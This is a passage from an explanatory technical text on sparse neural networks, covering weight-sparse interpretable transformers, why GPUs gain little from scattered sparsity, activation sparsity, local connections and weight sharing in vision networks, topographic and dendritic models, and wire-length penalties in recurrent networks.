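Zhang and colleagues wanted sparse language models that would need little compute to run. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made far sparser ones so that they would be easier to interpret. In a dense network, each neuron usually takes part in many unrelated computations, which makes it hard to understand. A neuron with only a few connections should be easier to follow.

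The researchers trained transformers on Python code. After every update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The limit on activations was milder, with about a quarter non-zero.

When Gao and colleagues held the total size fixed and removed more weights, the models got worse at predicting code but easier to interpret. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improved both prediction and interpretability. Doubling the width gives each matrix four times as many positions for its weights, so the same number of weights can form patterns that the narrower model cannot. It also halves the number of connections per neuron. The wide sparse MobileNet had the same advantage, but this result is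 in a transformer at a much lower density.

To measure interpretability, they used 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, freezing everything else at its average activity. These parts, called circuits, had about one-sixteenth as many connections in a sparse model as in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

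The ratio of 16 holds for this method of finding circuits, and other methods may give a different ratio. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers, with densities from 0.75 to 0.1, to choose the next step in short logical proofs. The circuits of a dense model and a model with a density of 0.25 seemed to use mostly the same attention heads. But many heads had tied scores, and when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random instead of by a fixed rule, most of the overlap disappeared. Comparing which parts two circuits share, as they did, is less robust than comparing the circuits' sizes.

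The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains an unsolved problem, and Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

### Why missing weights save so little time

Tensor Cores, the fast circuits that do most of a GPU's arithmetic, cannot skip the unnecessary multiplications in a sparse model, even one that keeps only a thousandth of its weights. They multiply solid blocks of numbers that lie next to each other in memory. If the non-zero weights are scattered, the GPU must either load whole blocks and multiply mostly by zero, which saves nothing, or fetch each weight separately and use its much slower general-purpose units. Gao and colleagues put the peak speeds of NVIDIA's H100 at about 989 trillion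 operations per second for the Tensor Cores and about 60 trillion for everything else.

A dense layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons needs 4,096 × 4,096 × 1,000 multiplications and as many additions to process 1,000 input vectors at once. These roughly 33.6 billion operations take 34 microseconds at peak speed. The table shows what happens if the general-purpose units do only the necessary work.

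| Density | Reduction in arithmetic | Time at peak speed | Compared with dense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 56 microseconds | 1.6 times slower |
| 0.06 | 17 times | 34 microseconds | the same |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 5.6 microseconds | 6 times faster |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 0.56 microseconds | 61 times faster |

Most of the sparse networks in this section have densities between 0.05 and 0.3, where scattered weights would save almost no time or make computation slower. Real programs fall short of these peak figures because they also have to look up where each weight belongs. Gao and colleagues found that the general-purpose units were faster than the Tensor Cores only when fewer than 1% of the weights were non-zero.

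Training is even harder to speed up. Each step needs three matrix products, which are of equal size in a dense network: the forward pass, the error signal for the layer below, and the change to the weights. The first two multiply by the sparse weights. The third multiplies the layer's inputs by its error signals, both of which are dense, and produces a value for every possible connection, including the missing ones. Even if the first two products took no time, a training step would be only three times faster. RigL computes values for the missing connections only occasionally, which could get around this. Gao and colleagues mention a similar method as a possible remedy but had not built it into their training, and they also kept the optimiser's running statistics for every weight.

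Sparsity patterns that suit the hardware can help. Recent NVIDIA chips can skip two weights in every group of four, for a gain of at most twofold, though Gao and colleagues measured less than that. Solid blocks would be better. G2GNet is partly built this way, and its designers present its groups as friendly to hardware, but only 49% of its weights lie in matching groups, and the rest are scattered at random.

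Other chips could be designed to skip zeros. Gao and colleagues argue that these would never quite match chips built for dense computation, because the wiring needed to send any weight to any arithmetic unit takes up space that could have held more arithmetic units.

### Sparse activity pays off sooner

Sparse activity avoids part of this problem. The weights stay dense and contiguous in memory, and the program skips neurons that are silent for the current token. For each active neuron it reads a whole row or column of weights, which a GPU handles far more efficiently than scattered single weights.

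In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues at Sakana AI and NVIDIA (2026) trained language models to have sparse activity in their feedforward blocks, which sit between the attention layers and hold most of the weights. They used ReLU units, which can output exact zeros, and added a small penalty on total activity to the loss. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 hidden neurons per block, the penalty reduced the number of neurons active in each block for an average token from 911 to fewer than 30, or about 0.5%.

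The recommended penalty barely changed accuracy. The average score on seven reasoning and knowledge tests was 46.2% with it and 46.4% without it. Scores began to fall when fewer than about 0.5% of the neurons were active, so the recommended setting is close to the limit. The number of active neurons also varies widely between tokens. Fragments of web addresses activate few neurons, words such as "formaldehyde" activate many, and some tokens activate more than ten times the average.

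Earlier attempts to use such sparsity often ran slower than dense code because finding and packing the non-zero values took a separate pass over the data. Cetin and colleagues wrote GPU programs that pack the values in small tiles while the Tensor Cores are computing them. For training, they store most tokens compactly and keep a dense backup for the few with many active neurons.

Their results for a range of model sizes show real savings:

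| Parameters | Test score, dense and sparse | Speed in use | Energy per token | Training speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 40.4%, 40.4% | +17.0% | −11.8% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | 44.6%, 44.7% | +18.1% | −14.6% | +7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4%, 46.2% | +18.8% | −15.0% | +11.6% |
| 2 billion | 49.1%, 48.8% | +20.5% | −17.0% | +21.9% |

A speed gain of 20% may look small when over 99% of the neurons are silent. In larger models, feedforward blocks do about 80% of the arithmetic. If silent neurons required no computation and 0.5% were active, the remaining work would be roughly 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.204 of the original, and the model should run about 4.9 times faster.

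But the program has to find out which neurons are silent. A modern feedforward block has three weight matrices of equal size, and the first one, the gate, decides which neurons are active. The program must compute it in full and can skip work only in the other two. The remaining share is then

0.2 + 0.8 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.005) = 0.47

which makes the model 2.1 times faster on paper. The largest model actually ran 1.2 times faster. The gap between 2.1 and 1.2 is mostly the price of doing the sparse part on slower units and of moving the data around, though feedforward blocks may also do less than 80% of the work in a model this small.

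The gains grew with model size, partly because larger models had fewer active neurons, an average of 24 at two billion parameters compared with 39 at half a billion. The training figure for the largest model also benefits from a larger batch, which fit in memory because the sparse activity took up less space.

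## Local connections in vision networks

A fixed random wiring pattern lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet. But the "dense" ResNet-50 in that comparison already has a fixed sparse pattern, because each neuron connects only to a small patch of the layer below. Nearly all image networks of the 2010s had this local wiring, which resembles the visual cortex. They also had a second restriction, weight sharing, which the brain cannot enforce directly. Researchers have removed each restriction in turn to measure how much accuracy depends on it.

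### Small patches and shared weights

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. Take a row of inputs and a row of neurons, and let wᵢⱼ be the weight from input j to neuron i. Three common kinds of layer differ only in what they allow these weights to be:

- In a fully connected layer, every wᵢⱼ can take any value.
- In a locally connected layer, wᵢⱼ is zero unless positions i and j are close together. Each neuron has its own weights for its own patch.
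- In a convolutional layer, wᵢⱼ is also zero for distant positions, and it depends only on the difference i − j. All neurons therefore apply the same filter to their different patches.

For a 32 × 32 greyscale image, with one neuron per pixel and 3 × 3 patches, the number of different weights is as follows (ignoring the edges of the image).

| Layer | One neuron per position | 64 neurons per position |
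| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 1,048,576 | 67,108,864 |
| Locally connected | 9,216 | 589,824 |
| Convolutional | 9 | 576 |

Local connections cut the number of weights by a factor of 114, and sharing weights across positions cuts it by a further factor of 1,024. Sharing saves memory but not arithmetic, since a local layer does 9,216 multiplications per filter with or without it.

Sharing weights also means that a network has to learn each feature only once. If it learns to detect vertical edges on the left of images, it can detect them on the right too. When the image shifts by a pixel, the pattern of responses also shifts by a pixel.

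Local connections are biologically realistic, since neurons in the visual cortex sample small areas of the visual field. Bartunov and colleagues find no empirical support for exact weight sharing, and a synapse that changes in response to local signals could not copy a change made elsewhere in the cortex.

### What happens without sharing

The locally connected network of Bartunov and colleagues did worse on ImageNet than their convolutional one, but it was also thinner. Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021) made a closer comparison in *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, training the same residual networks with and without weight sharing. They used a 20-layer network for the three smaller datasets and an 18-layer network of half the usual width for ImageNet. The table gives top-1 accuracy, including results for two methods meant to compensate for the lack of weight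 sharing.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 88.3% | 59.2% | 38.6% | 63.5% |
| Locally connected | 80.9% | 49.8% | 29.6% | 46.7% |
| Local, 16 shifted copies of each image | 85.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% | not run |
| Local, "sleep" every 100 batches | 82.0% | 52.8% | 37.1% | 54.5% |
| Local, "sleep" every 10 batches | 85.1% | 55.7% | 37.4% | 59.3% |
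| Local, "sleep" after every batch | 87.4% | 58.7% | 41.6% | 61.7% |

Removing weight sharing lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points on the small datasets and by almost 17 on ImageNet. The locally connected network could represent everything the convolutional one can by using the same weights at every position. The drop therefore comes from estimation and optimisation, because the network has to learn the same feature separately at each position and sees too few examples there.

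One remedy is to show the network each image in several positions, so that neurons across the image learn to respond alike. Training on sixteen shifted copies of each image recovered about half of the lost accuracy on Tiny ImageNet and more on the CIFAR datasets. Pogodin and colleagues doubt that animals learn this way, since an animal sees any one image in only a handful of positions. Training on sixteen copies of each ImageNet image would also have taken almost three months on their computers.

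### A sleep phase that evens out the weights

Their other remedy interrupts training with a phase loosely modelled on sleep. Side connections within a layer make it produce a repeating pattern of activity, so that neurons at different positions in the next layer all receive the same input x. Each neuron then changes its weights by

Δwᵢ ∝ −(zᵢ − z̄)x − γ(wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)

Here zᵢ is the neuron's response, z̄ is the average response of the group, and wᵢ⁰ holds the neuron's weights at the start of the sleep phase. A neuron that responds more than average weakens its connections from the active inputs, and one that responds less strengthens them. The last term, with strength γ, keeps the weights close to what the network learned while awake. An inhibitory neuron could supply the average, so the rule needs only locally available signals.

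Suppose two neurons have one input each, with starting weights of 0.2 and 0.6, and the input has an average square of 1. Each weight settles at (0.4 + γw⁰)/(1 + γ), where w⁰ is its starting value and 0.4 is the average of the two starting values. With γ = 0.1, the weights end up almost equal, at about 0.38 and 0.42.

With 3 × 3 patches, neurons three positions apart equalise their weights, so each filter ends up with nine sets of weights instead of one. In the table's example, a layer with one neuron per position would have 81 different weights, compared with 9 for the convolution and 9,216 for the local layer. When sleep followed every batch, this partial sharing brought accuracy within two points of the convolutional network on ImageNet and above it on Tiny ImageNet.

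The network's sleep phases are much too frequent to match real sleep, as Pogodin and colleagues acknowledge. When it slept after every 100 batches of ImageNet, or 25,600 images, it was nine points behind. People move their eyes about three times a second, so they get roughly 170,000 glimpses in a waking day. A smaller learning rate would make the weights drift apart more slowly, which might allow less frequent sleep, but they did not test this.

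The large experiments also skipped the sleep dynamics. Pogodin and colleagues simulated the rule only in a layer of 100 neurons, where it took minutes of simulated time, and in the image networks they simply set each group's weights to their average. The scheme requires precise side connections, and the network still learned by backpropagation while awake. (Local learning rules have mostly done worse than backpropagation on locally connected networks.)

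Partial sharing also made the networks more like the brain as measured by Brain-Score, a set of tests that compare a network's responses with recordings from primate visual cortex and with behaviour. The average score was 0.357 for the convolutional network, 0.349 for the purely local one and 0.396 for the local one with a sleep phase after every batch.

### Vision transformers and the amount of data

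A vision transformer relaxes the other restriction, locality. It cuts an image into square patches, typically 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and applies the same weights to each. Its attention layers then let every patch draw information from every other patch, however far apart they are. This removes most of the locality found in the brain. As Pogodin and colleagues point out, transformers still need weight sharing, which the brain lacks.

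Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in 2020 in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*. When they trained it on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. After training on about 300 million images, the largest version reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a leading convolutional network trained on the same collection.

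This is what we would expect from splitting error into approximation and estimation error. Local filters build in the fact that neighbouring pixels in an image are related, which a transformer has to learn from data. With 300 million images instead of 1.3 million, the √(d/n) bound on estimation error shrinks by a factor of about 15, so building in that fact helps less. A network that can combine distant patches can then benefit from doing so.

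The crossover point also depends on the training method. Touvron and colleagues soon reached 83.1% with a transformer trained on ImageNet alone, by heavily cropping, distorting and mixing the training images. These altered images made up for the lack of data, much as Pogodin's shifted copies made up for the lack of weight sharing.

Large vision models have mostly used transformers since then. Meta's DINOv3, from August 2025, is a transformer with about seven billion weights, trained on 1.7 billion unlabelled images. Meta also trained much smaller convolutional networks to imitate it, for devices with little computing power. Some transformers have returned to local connections to save computation. In all but four layers of the vision part of Qwen2.5-VL, also from 2025, patches exchange information only with nearby patches.

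### Maps in the visual cortex

Neurons in the visual cortex are wired locally and also arranged by what they respond to. In the first visual area, V1, neighbouring neurons respond most to edges of similar orientation, and the preferred orientation changes smoothly across the surface. Higher areas have clusters of neurons that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places. One explanation is that neurons with related functions need to exchange signals, so placing them together keeps the wires short. Standard networks have no such maps, because their neurons have no positions beyond the part of the image they receive input from.

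To create maps, modellers assign each neuron a place on a simulated sheet of cortex and add a spatial term to the loss that rewards neighbours for being alike. The network then has to balance two goals, and the weight of the spatial term sets the balance. (Penalising the length of connections directly is a related method, which modellers have applied mainly to recurrent networks.)

#### TDANN

The topographic deep artificial neural network (TDANN) of 2024 is a ResNet-18 with such a sheet for each layer. In *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, Margalit, Lee and colleagues trained it on ImageNet without labels, by teaching it to recognise two altered versions of an image as the same. The spatial term pushes neurons that are closer together on the sheet to have more correlated responses. A linear classifier trained on the finished network's features reached 43.9% accuracy with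 the spatial term and 48.5% without it.

In return, the network developed smooth orientation maps like those of macaque V1 and patches selective for faces and places, similar in number and size to those in people. These features were most brain-like when the weight of the spatial term was between 0.1 and 0.25. The network formed no maps without the spatial term, and the maps deteriorated when its weight was much larger.

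Whether the spatial term makes the responses themselves more brain-like depends on the test. When Margalit and colleagues predicted brain responses from weighted combinations of the network's neurons, the spatial term made no difference. When they matched single neurons to single voxels, the small volumes measured by a brain scanner, the TDANN did clearly better, and it did best at the same spatial weight of 0.25.

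The spatial term also lowered the dimension of the representation from 27.8 to 13.2, which is closer to the 16.7 found in the human brain region that the layer was meant to model. In the theory of the fly's mushroom body, by contrast, a higher dimension helps a simple readout separate arbitrary smells. Although the network matched the brain more closely, its classifier was less accurate.

Margalit and colleagues also estimated how much wiring the sheets would need by placing virtual fibres between successive sheets until every active neuron was near one. Stronger spatial terms grouped the active neurons and reduced the total fibre length but lowered accuracy, so the preferred weight is a compromise between short wiring and accuracy.

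#### TopoNets

Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, tried to reduce the loss of accuracy with a different spatial term. It acts on the weights instead of the responses. For each layer, the program arranges the neurons (in a convolutional network, the filters) on a sheet, blurs the sheet, and rewards similarity between the original weights and the blurred ones:

total loss = training loss − τ × (average cosine similarity between the sheet and its blurred copy)

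Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If three neighbours have weights of 1, 1 and 1, averaging them changes nothing, so the similarity is 1. If the weights are 3, 0 and 0, averaging gives 1, 1 and 1, and the similarity drops to 0.58. A larger τ makes the maps smoother.

On a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with labels, the term lowered accuracy by 7% when it applied to all 19 convolutional layers and by 3% when it applied only at the eight places where a TDANN has its sheets. At the highest strength, τ = 50, accuracy fell by 25%. A ResNet-50 with the weakest setting, τ = 1, performed about as well as an ordinary ResNet-18, so even a mild map removed most of the benefit of a much deeper network. In *Credit-Based Self Organizing Maps*, Dehghani, Qian and colleagues (2025) also aim for maps with little loss of accuracy, building on self-organising maps,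 an older method of placing similar neurons together.

On Brain-Score, the headline comparison is with the TDANN, which the TopoNet beats in all four visual areas tested. Deb and colleagues also report the scores of the ordinary ResNet-18, and against that control the result is mixed:

| Network | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT (object areas) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.691 | 0.304 | 0.235 | 0.595 |
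| TopoNet, τ = 10 | 0.712 | 0.304 | 0.292 | 0.572 |
| TDANN | 0.693 | 0.178 | 0.279 | 0.426 |

The map improved the match with V4, barely changed V1 and V2, and slightly worsened the match with IT, the area known for its face patches.

The gain in efficiency is better supported. When Deb and colleagues removed the smallest weights from each network, TopoNets lost less accuracy than ordinary networks. In a language model, neighbouring neurons on the sheet had such similar weights that one neuron could replace several. Shrinking the mapped layers by 80% reduced the whole model from 125.6 million to 102.3 million parameters and largely preserved its performance when τ was high. Unlike removing individual weights, this leaves a solid block of weights. The same method reduced the accuracy of convolutional networks to zero.

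#### All-TNN

Both of these networks keep weight sharing in their convolutional layers, while the all-topographic neural network (All-TNN) drops it. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) gave each neuron its own weights and a place on a sheet, and added a smoothness term of strength α that encourages neighbours to have similar weights. They trained the network on ecoset, a collection of photographs in 565 everyday categories. The controls were a convolutional network and a locally connected network without the smoothness term, both with the same number of neurons.

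To compare the networks with people, Lu and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to identify objects that appeared for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 places on a screen. They then mapped how accuracy varied with position for each object category. The first match in the table is the correlation between the human and network maps. The second compares how the human and network maps differ between categories, which removes biases common to all categories, such as better vision in the centre. Noise in the human data limits these scores to about 0.87 and 0.67, respectively.

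| Network | Accuracy | Estimated energy (convolutional = 100) | Match with human maps | Match of category differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 43.2% | 100 | 0.096 | 0.020 |
| Locally connected | 36.9% | 9.7 | 0.235 | 0.081 |
| All-TNN, α = 1 | 34.5% | 9.2 | 0.292 | 0.070 |
| All-TNN, α = 10 | 36.0% | 6.2 | 0.306 | 0.185 |
| All-TNN, α = 100 | 35.8% | 3.5 | 0.333 | 0.153 |

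Dropping weight sharing accounts for most of the change in accuracy and energy. It lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, and the smoothness term lowered it by another one to two. The weakest smoothness term gave the lowest accuracy, so accuracy did not fall steadily as α increased. The smoothness term had its clearest effect on energy and on the match of category differences, which more than doubled between the locally connected network and the All-TNN with α = 10. Even the best networks are far from the human ceiling.

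The energy figure is an estimate of what the networks would use if they were made of real neurons. It adds up the size of each neuron's summed input and its output. It leaves out the storage of separate weights for every position, so it does not mean that an All-TNN would run on a thirtieth of the electricity.

The maps did show where the network concentrated its resources. Ecoset photographs usually have the object near the middle, and All-TNNs developed varied detectors there and uniform ones near the edges. When Lu and colleagues shifted all the training images towards the bottom right, the varied region moved with them. Silencing the 25% of neurons in the most uniform regions cut the accuracy of the α = 10 network from 35.9% to 29.1%, while silencing the 25% in the most varied regions cut it to 10.2%.

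All-TNNs also came closer to the convolutional network's accuracy, reaching 41.0%, when Lu and colleagues trained them without labels and then added a linear classifier. This training alters the images much more heavily, so the gain may come from seeing objects in more positions. The networks' maps still matched human maps well overall, at 0.271, but the differences between categories no longer matched.

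### Neurons with dendrites

A cortical neuron receives inputs on its dendrites, and each branch can respond strongly to its own inputs before the cell body combines the results. Chavlis and Poirazi built this structure into small image classifiers in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2024; journal version 2025).

Each of their neurons has several dendrites. A dendrite receives 16 pixels, applies weights and an activation function, and passes the result through one "cable" weight to a single cell body. The cell body adds up the inputs from its dendrites and applies a second activation function. This makes a network with two hidden layers and very sparse, tree-shaped connections, and backpropagation can train it as usual.

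The baseline is a fully connected network with two hidden layers. The version that scored highest on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST had 2,048 and 512 neurons. A dendritic network with the same number of units, four dendrites to each cell body, would need far fewer weights:

| Connections | Fully connected | Dendritic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 784 pixels to first layer | 1,605,632 | 32,768 |
| First layer to second | 1,048,576 | 2,048 |
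| Second layer to 10 classes | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| Total | 2,659,328 | 39,936 |

Chavlis and Poirazi tried several ways of choosing the pixels. The table gives the best accuracy each type of network reached at any size, averaged over five runs. EMNIST has 47 classes of handwritten letters and digits.

| Network | Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 89.3% | 83.4% | 49.1% |
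| Dendrites, 16 random pixels | 89.6% | 82.7% | 52.5% |
| Dendrites, 16 neighbouring pixels | 90.3% | 83.2% | 57.0% |
| Dendrites, all pixels | 90.2% | 84.1% | 60.1% |

Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of locality without weight sharing, because the dendrites have the same number of inputs and differ only in whether the pixels are neighbours. Locality raised accuracy by 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by less than a point on the simpler images. The most accurate dendritic network on CIFAR-10 received input from every pixel, so restricting the inputs saved weights but lowered accuracy by three points. The networks with 16 inputs per dendrite matched the fully connected network's best accuracy with 10 to 1,000 times fewer weights, depending on the dataset.

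The weak baseline makes these results look better than they are. All the networks trained with the same default settings, and the large fully connected ones overfitted. Dropout (randomly silencing neurons during training), other learning rates and early stopping all reduced the overfitting, though not to the level of the dendritic networks. Even so, 49.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low. The dense perceptron in the Cannistraci-Hebb experiments scored 62.85%, more than any of the dendritic networks, and Pogodin's locally connected network scored 80.9%.

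The best control for the dendrites' tree shape is a network with equally sparse but random connections. When this control also chose its input pixels the same way as the dendritic network, much of the dendritic network's advantage disappeared, though some remained. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from sparse, local inputs, and a smaller part from the branches.

The difference was larger when each training batch contained images of only one class. After 50 rounds through the clothing classes, the fully connected network reached 28.5%, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points between runs, and the dendritic network with local inputs reached 59.7%. Sparse trees may limit how much training on a batch of shoes disrupts the weights used to recognize shirts. But this is an easier problem than continual learning because the network saw each class repeatedly.

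The dendritic networks have fewer weights than the dense network, but training them takes more arithmetic because the program holds the missing weights at zero with a mask, as in the RigL replication. IMBB's *Artificial neural networks with dendrites* (2025), an announcement from the researchers' institute, nonetheless presents them as a possible solution to the high energy use of AI systems.

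## Penalties on wire length

Image networks benefit from local connections because neighbouring pixels are related. Neurons in an ordinary recurrent network have no neighbours in this sense, since any neuron can connect to any other. Modellers therefore give each neuron a position and penalise or forbid long connections. Several studies report that this makes the networks' structure more like a brain's and helps them learn, though the evidence for better learning is weaker.

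### The price of a connection

An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of all the weights, multiplies the total by a strength λ and adds the result to the loss. This pushes to zero any weight that the task does not need enough. Spatially embedded recurrent networks use a version in which the price of a connection also depends on where it runs:

L = L_task + λ‖W ⊙ D ⊙ C‖

L_task is the ordinary loss, and W holds the recurrent weights. D holds the distance between every pair of neurons, and C holds their communicability, a measure of how easily signals pass between them through the whole network. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and the bars mean summing the absolute values. A connection from neuron i to neuron j adds λ × |Wᵢⱼ| × Dᵢⱼ × Cᵢⱼ to the total loss.

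To compute C, the program divides each absolute weight by √(sᵢsⱼ), where sᵢ is the sum of neuron i's absolute weights. Calling the result A, it then calculates

C = A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

A covers direct connections, A² covers two-step routes, A³ covers three-step routes, and so on, with longer routes counting for less. The program ignores the diagonal, which covers routes from a neuron back to itself.

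In this example, three neurons sit in a row, one unit apart, so the outer two are two units apart. Each pair has a two-way connection of weight 0.5, which counts once. Every neuron then has a strength of 1, and every pair has an A of 0.5 and a C of 0.70. With λ = 0.3, each short connection adds 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.70 ≈ 0.106 to the penalty, and the long one adds 0.211. Each connection is assumed to be either present at this weight or absent, and losing any one of them is assumed to raise the task loss by 0.15.

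| Connections kept | Penalty | Added task loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 0.422 | 0 | 0.422 |
| Both short ones | 0.249 | 0.15 | 0.399 |
| One short, one long | 0.374 | 0.15 | 0.524 |
| One short | 0.176 | 0.30 | 0.476 |
| None | 0 | 0.45 | 0.450 |

The network does best without the long connection. The outer neurons can still communicate through the middle one, so their communicability falls to 0.27 rather than zero. An ordinary L1 penalty of the same strength would add 0.15 for each connection regardless of its length. Every row would then total 0.45, and there would be no reason to drop one connection rather than another.

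### Modules from a simple task

In *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*, Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) trained networks with this loss on a one-step navigation problem. The network receives a goal, such as the upper right, and must retain it for ten time steps. It then receives two permitted directions and must choose the one that leads closer to the goal. The task has only 16 combinations of goal and directions.

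The trained networks shared four features with primate cortex. They were modular, with groups of neurons that connected mostly among themselves, and small-world, combining this local clustering with short routes between any two neurons. Neurons with similar functions ended up near each other, and single neurons responded to mixtures of task variables.

Modular wiring does not show that the networks learned better than ones with an L1 penalty. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, ran both losses on the same task, with neurons on an artificial grid and λ = 0.3 throughout. These are the average accuracies over 20 runs:

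| Neurons | L1 penalty | Spatial penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 62.4% | 90.0% |
| 160 | 62.3% | 75.6% |
| 312 | 62.5% | 62.4% |

A network that ignored the goal and picked one of the two permitted directions would be right half the time, so a network that scored 62% had learned little. The spatial penalty was far better in the smallest network and no better in the largest.

However, the two penalties were not equally strong. In a densely connected network of N neurons, the average communicability between two neurons is about 1.72/N, or 0.025 for 70 neurons. The same λ therefore penalizes a typical weight much less under the spatial loss, and the L1 networks may have done worse because their penalty was too strong. A fair test would choose λ separately for each loss.

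### How strong the penalty can be

Aslan and Nitschke, in *Paying the Price for Reach* (2025), varied the wire-length penalty λ from 0.01 to 0.25 in networks of 50, 100 and 200 neurons. Each network received a season as input, waited ten steps, then received a coloured food and had to decide whether to eat it. Aslan and Nitschke recommend a λ between 0.05 and 0.10, where the networks became sparser and more modular but could still reach at least 95% accuracy.

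That range describes how much penalty a network can tolerate. Accuracy peaked at a λ of 0.03 with 50 neurons, 0.05 with 100 and 0.01 with 200, so two of the three peaks lie below the recommended range. Networks with a small λ also learned faster. Accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between network sizes at any λ, which Aslan and Nitschke attribute to a task that all the networks could nearly master.

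The task also has a high baseline. Yellow food is safe in every season, black food is never safe, and each of the other four colours is safe in one season out of four. A network that ignored the season and ate only yellow food would be right in 20 of the 24 combinations, or 83.3%. The lowest average accuracy, 88.3% with 200 neurons and λ = 0.16, is only five points higher. The experiment included no L1 network for comparison, so it cannot show whether penalising distance works better than penalising weight alone.

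In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) made the two penalties comparable by dividing all distances by their average. They trained spiking networks, whose neurons send brief pulses as real neurons do, to recognise spoken digits. Signals took longer to travel between neurons that were further apart, and training could move the neurons. A network of 128 neurons on a flat sheet therefore learned 256 coordinates instead of 16,384 separate delays, with similar accuracy.

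Stronger penalties lowered accuracy. Penalizing distance made the networks more modular and their wiring more efficient. At the strongest penalty, networks not penalized for distance stopped using their recurrent connections, and removing those connections did not reduce accuracy further. So this task doesn't test recurrent wiring very well when the penalty is strong.

### Charging sparse networks for distance

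In the studies above, the penalty was used to make dense networks sparse. Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, started with sparse networks and kept the number of connections constant. Their penalty is the wiring cost, weighted by connection strength but not communicability, multiplied by a factor η. Each network had a density below 0.1 and 131 recurrent neurons at random positions on a circle.

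Three drop-and-regrow methods, including SET, moved the connections during training. Zhang and colleagues also changed the regrowth step, making the chance of a new connection inversely proportional to its length, so a candidate connection a tenth as long as another was ten times as likely to appear.

The tasks were reading MNIST digits row by row, dividing videos of hand gestures into phases, and recognising activities such as walking or lying down from body sensors. Test accuracy was higher with the wiring penalty than without it, for four types of recurrent network and all three rewiring methods. Zhang and colleagues also report gains over L1 and L2 penalties (L2 penalises squared weights).

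In the activity task, as the penalty strength η rose from 0.00001 to 0.01, accuracy first rose or stayed level and then fell, so the task was hard enough to show the harm from too large a penalty. Modularity and clustering peaked near the values of η that gave the best accuracy. In one network trained with the penalty, the neurons formed four modules, and removing one module often ruined accuracy on some activities but not others.

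The control had the same number of connections, a closer match than in most of these studies. The tuning was less equal, because the network with the wiring cost had an extra adjustable setting, η. The networks also differed in both the penalty and the regrowth rule, and these comparisons cannot separate their effects.

The neurons' positions were also arbitrary, and every neuron received all the inputs, so short connections could not have helped by matching structure in the data, as small patches do in images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that distances instead narrow the search for good weights by distinguishing connections that would otherwise be interchangeable.

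In a further test, the researchers gave the networks' neurons the same positions as those in a roundworm (279 neurons) and a sea squirt larva (177 neurons). At intermediate values of η, the trained networks had nearly the same distribution of connection lengths as the animals and still performed well. Accuracy improved only slightly, if at all, before it declined.

### Forbidding long connections

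Khona, Chandra and colleagues (2022), in *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints*, replaced the penalty with a rule. They placed the neurons on a square sheet and allowed connections only between neurons within a distance d of each other. The pattern of allowed connections did not change during training or depend on the task.

In the first experiment, each network trained simultaneously on 20 tasks that neuroscientists often use to study memory and decisions. The locally connected networks learned faster than dense ones. So did networks with d = 0, in which each neuron connected only to itself.

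Such a neuron multiplies its activity by its own weight at each step and adds the new input. With a weight of 1 it keeps a running total of its inputs, and with a weight near 0 it loses them almost at once. Khona and colleagues found that adding up inputs in this way was enough to solve the tasks. When they removed the neurons with large weights, performance fell to chance on every task except two that need no memory. The 20 tasks therefore provide little evidence about connections between neurons.

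A harder test added tasks in which the answer depended on the length of a delay or had to move steadily over time. Pools of self-connected neurons stayed below 50% on the main set of 84 tasks, even at about six times the size that the 20 tasks required. The table shows how various networks performed after 10,000 training steps.

| Network | Neurons | Non-zero weights | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
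| Local, d = 6 | 2,500 | 0.62 million | 79.9% |
| Local, d = 10 | 2,500 | 1.13 million | 81.5% |
| Dense, equal neurons | 2,500 | 6.58 million | 71% |
| Dense, similar number of weights | 676 | 0.55 million | 69% |
| Dense with L1, best of four strengths | 2,500 | 1.02 million | 73% |

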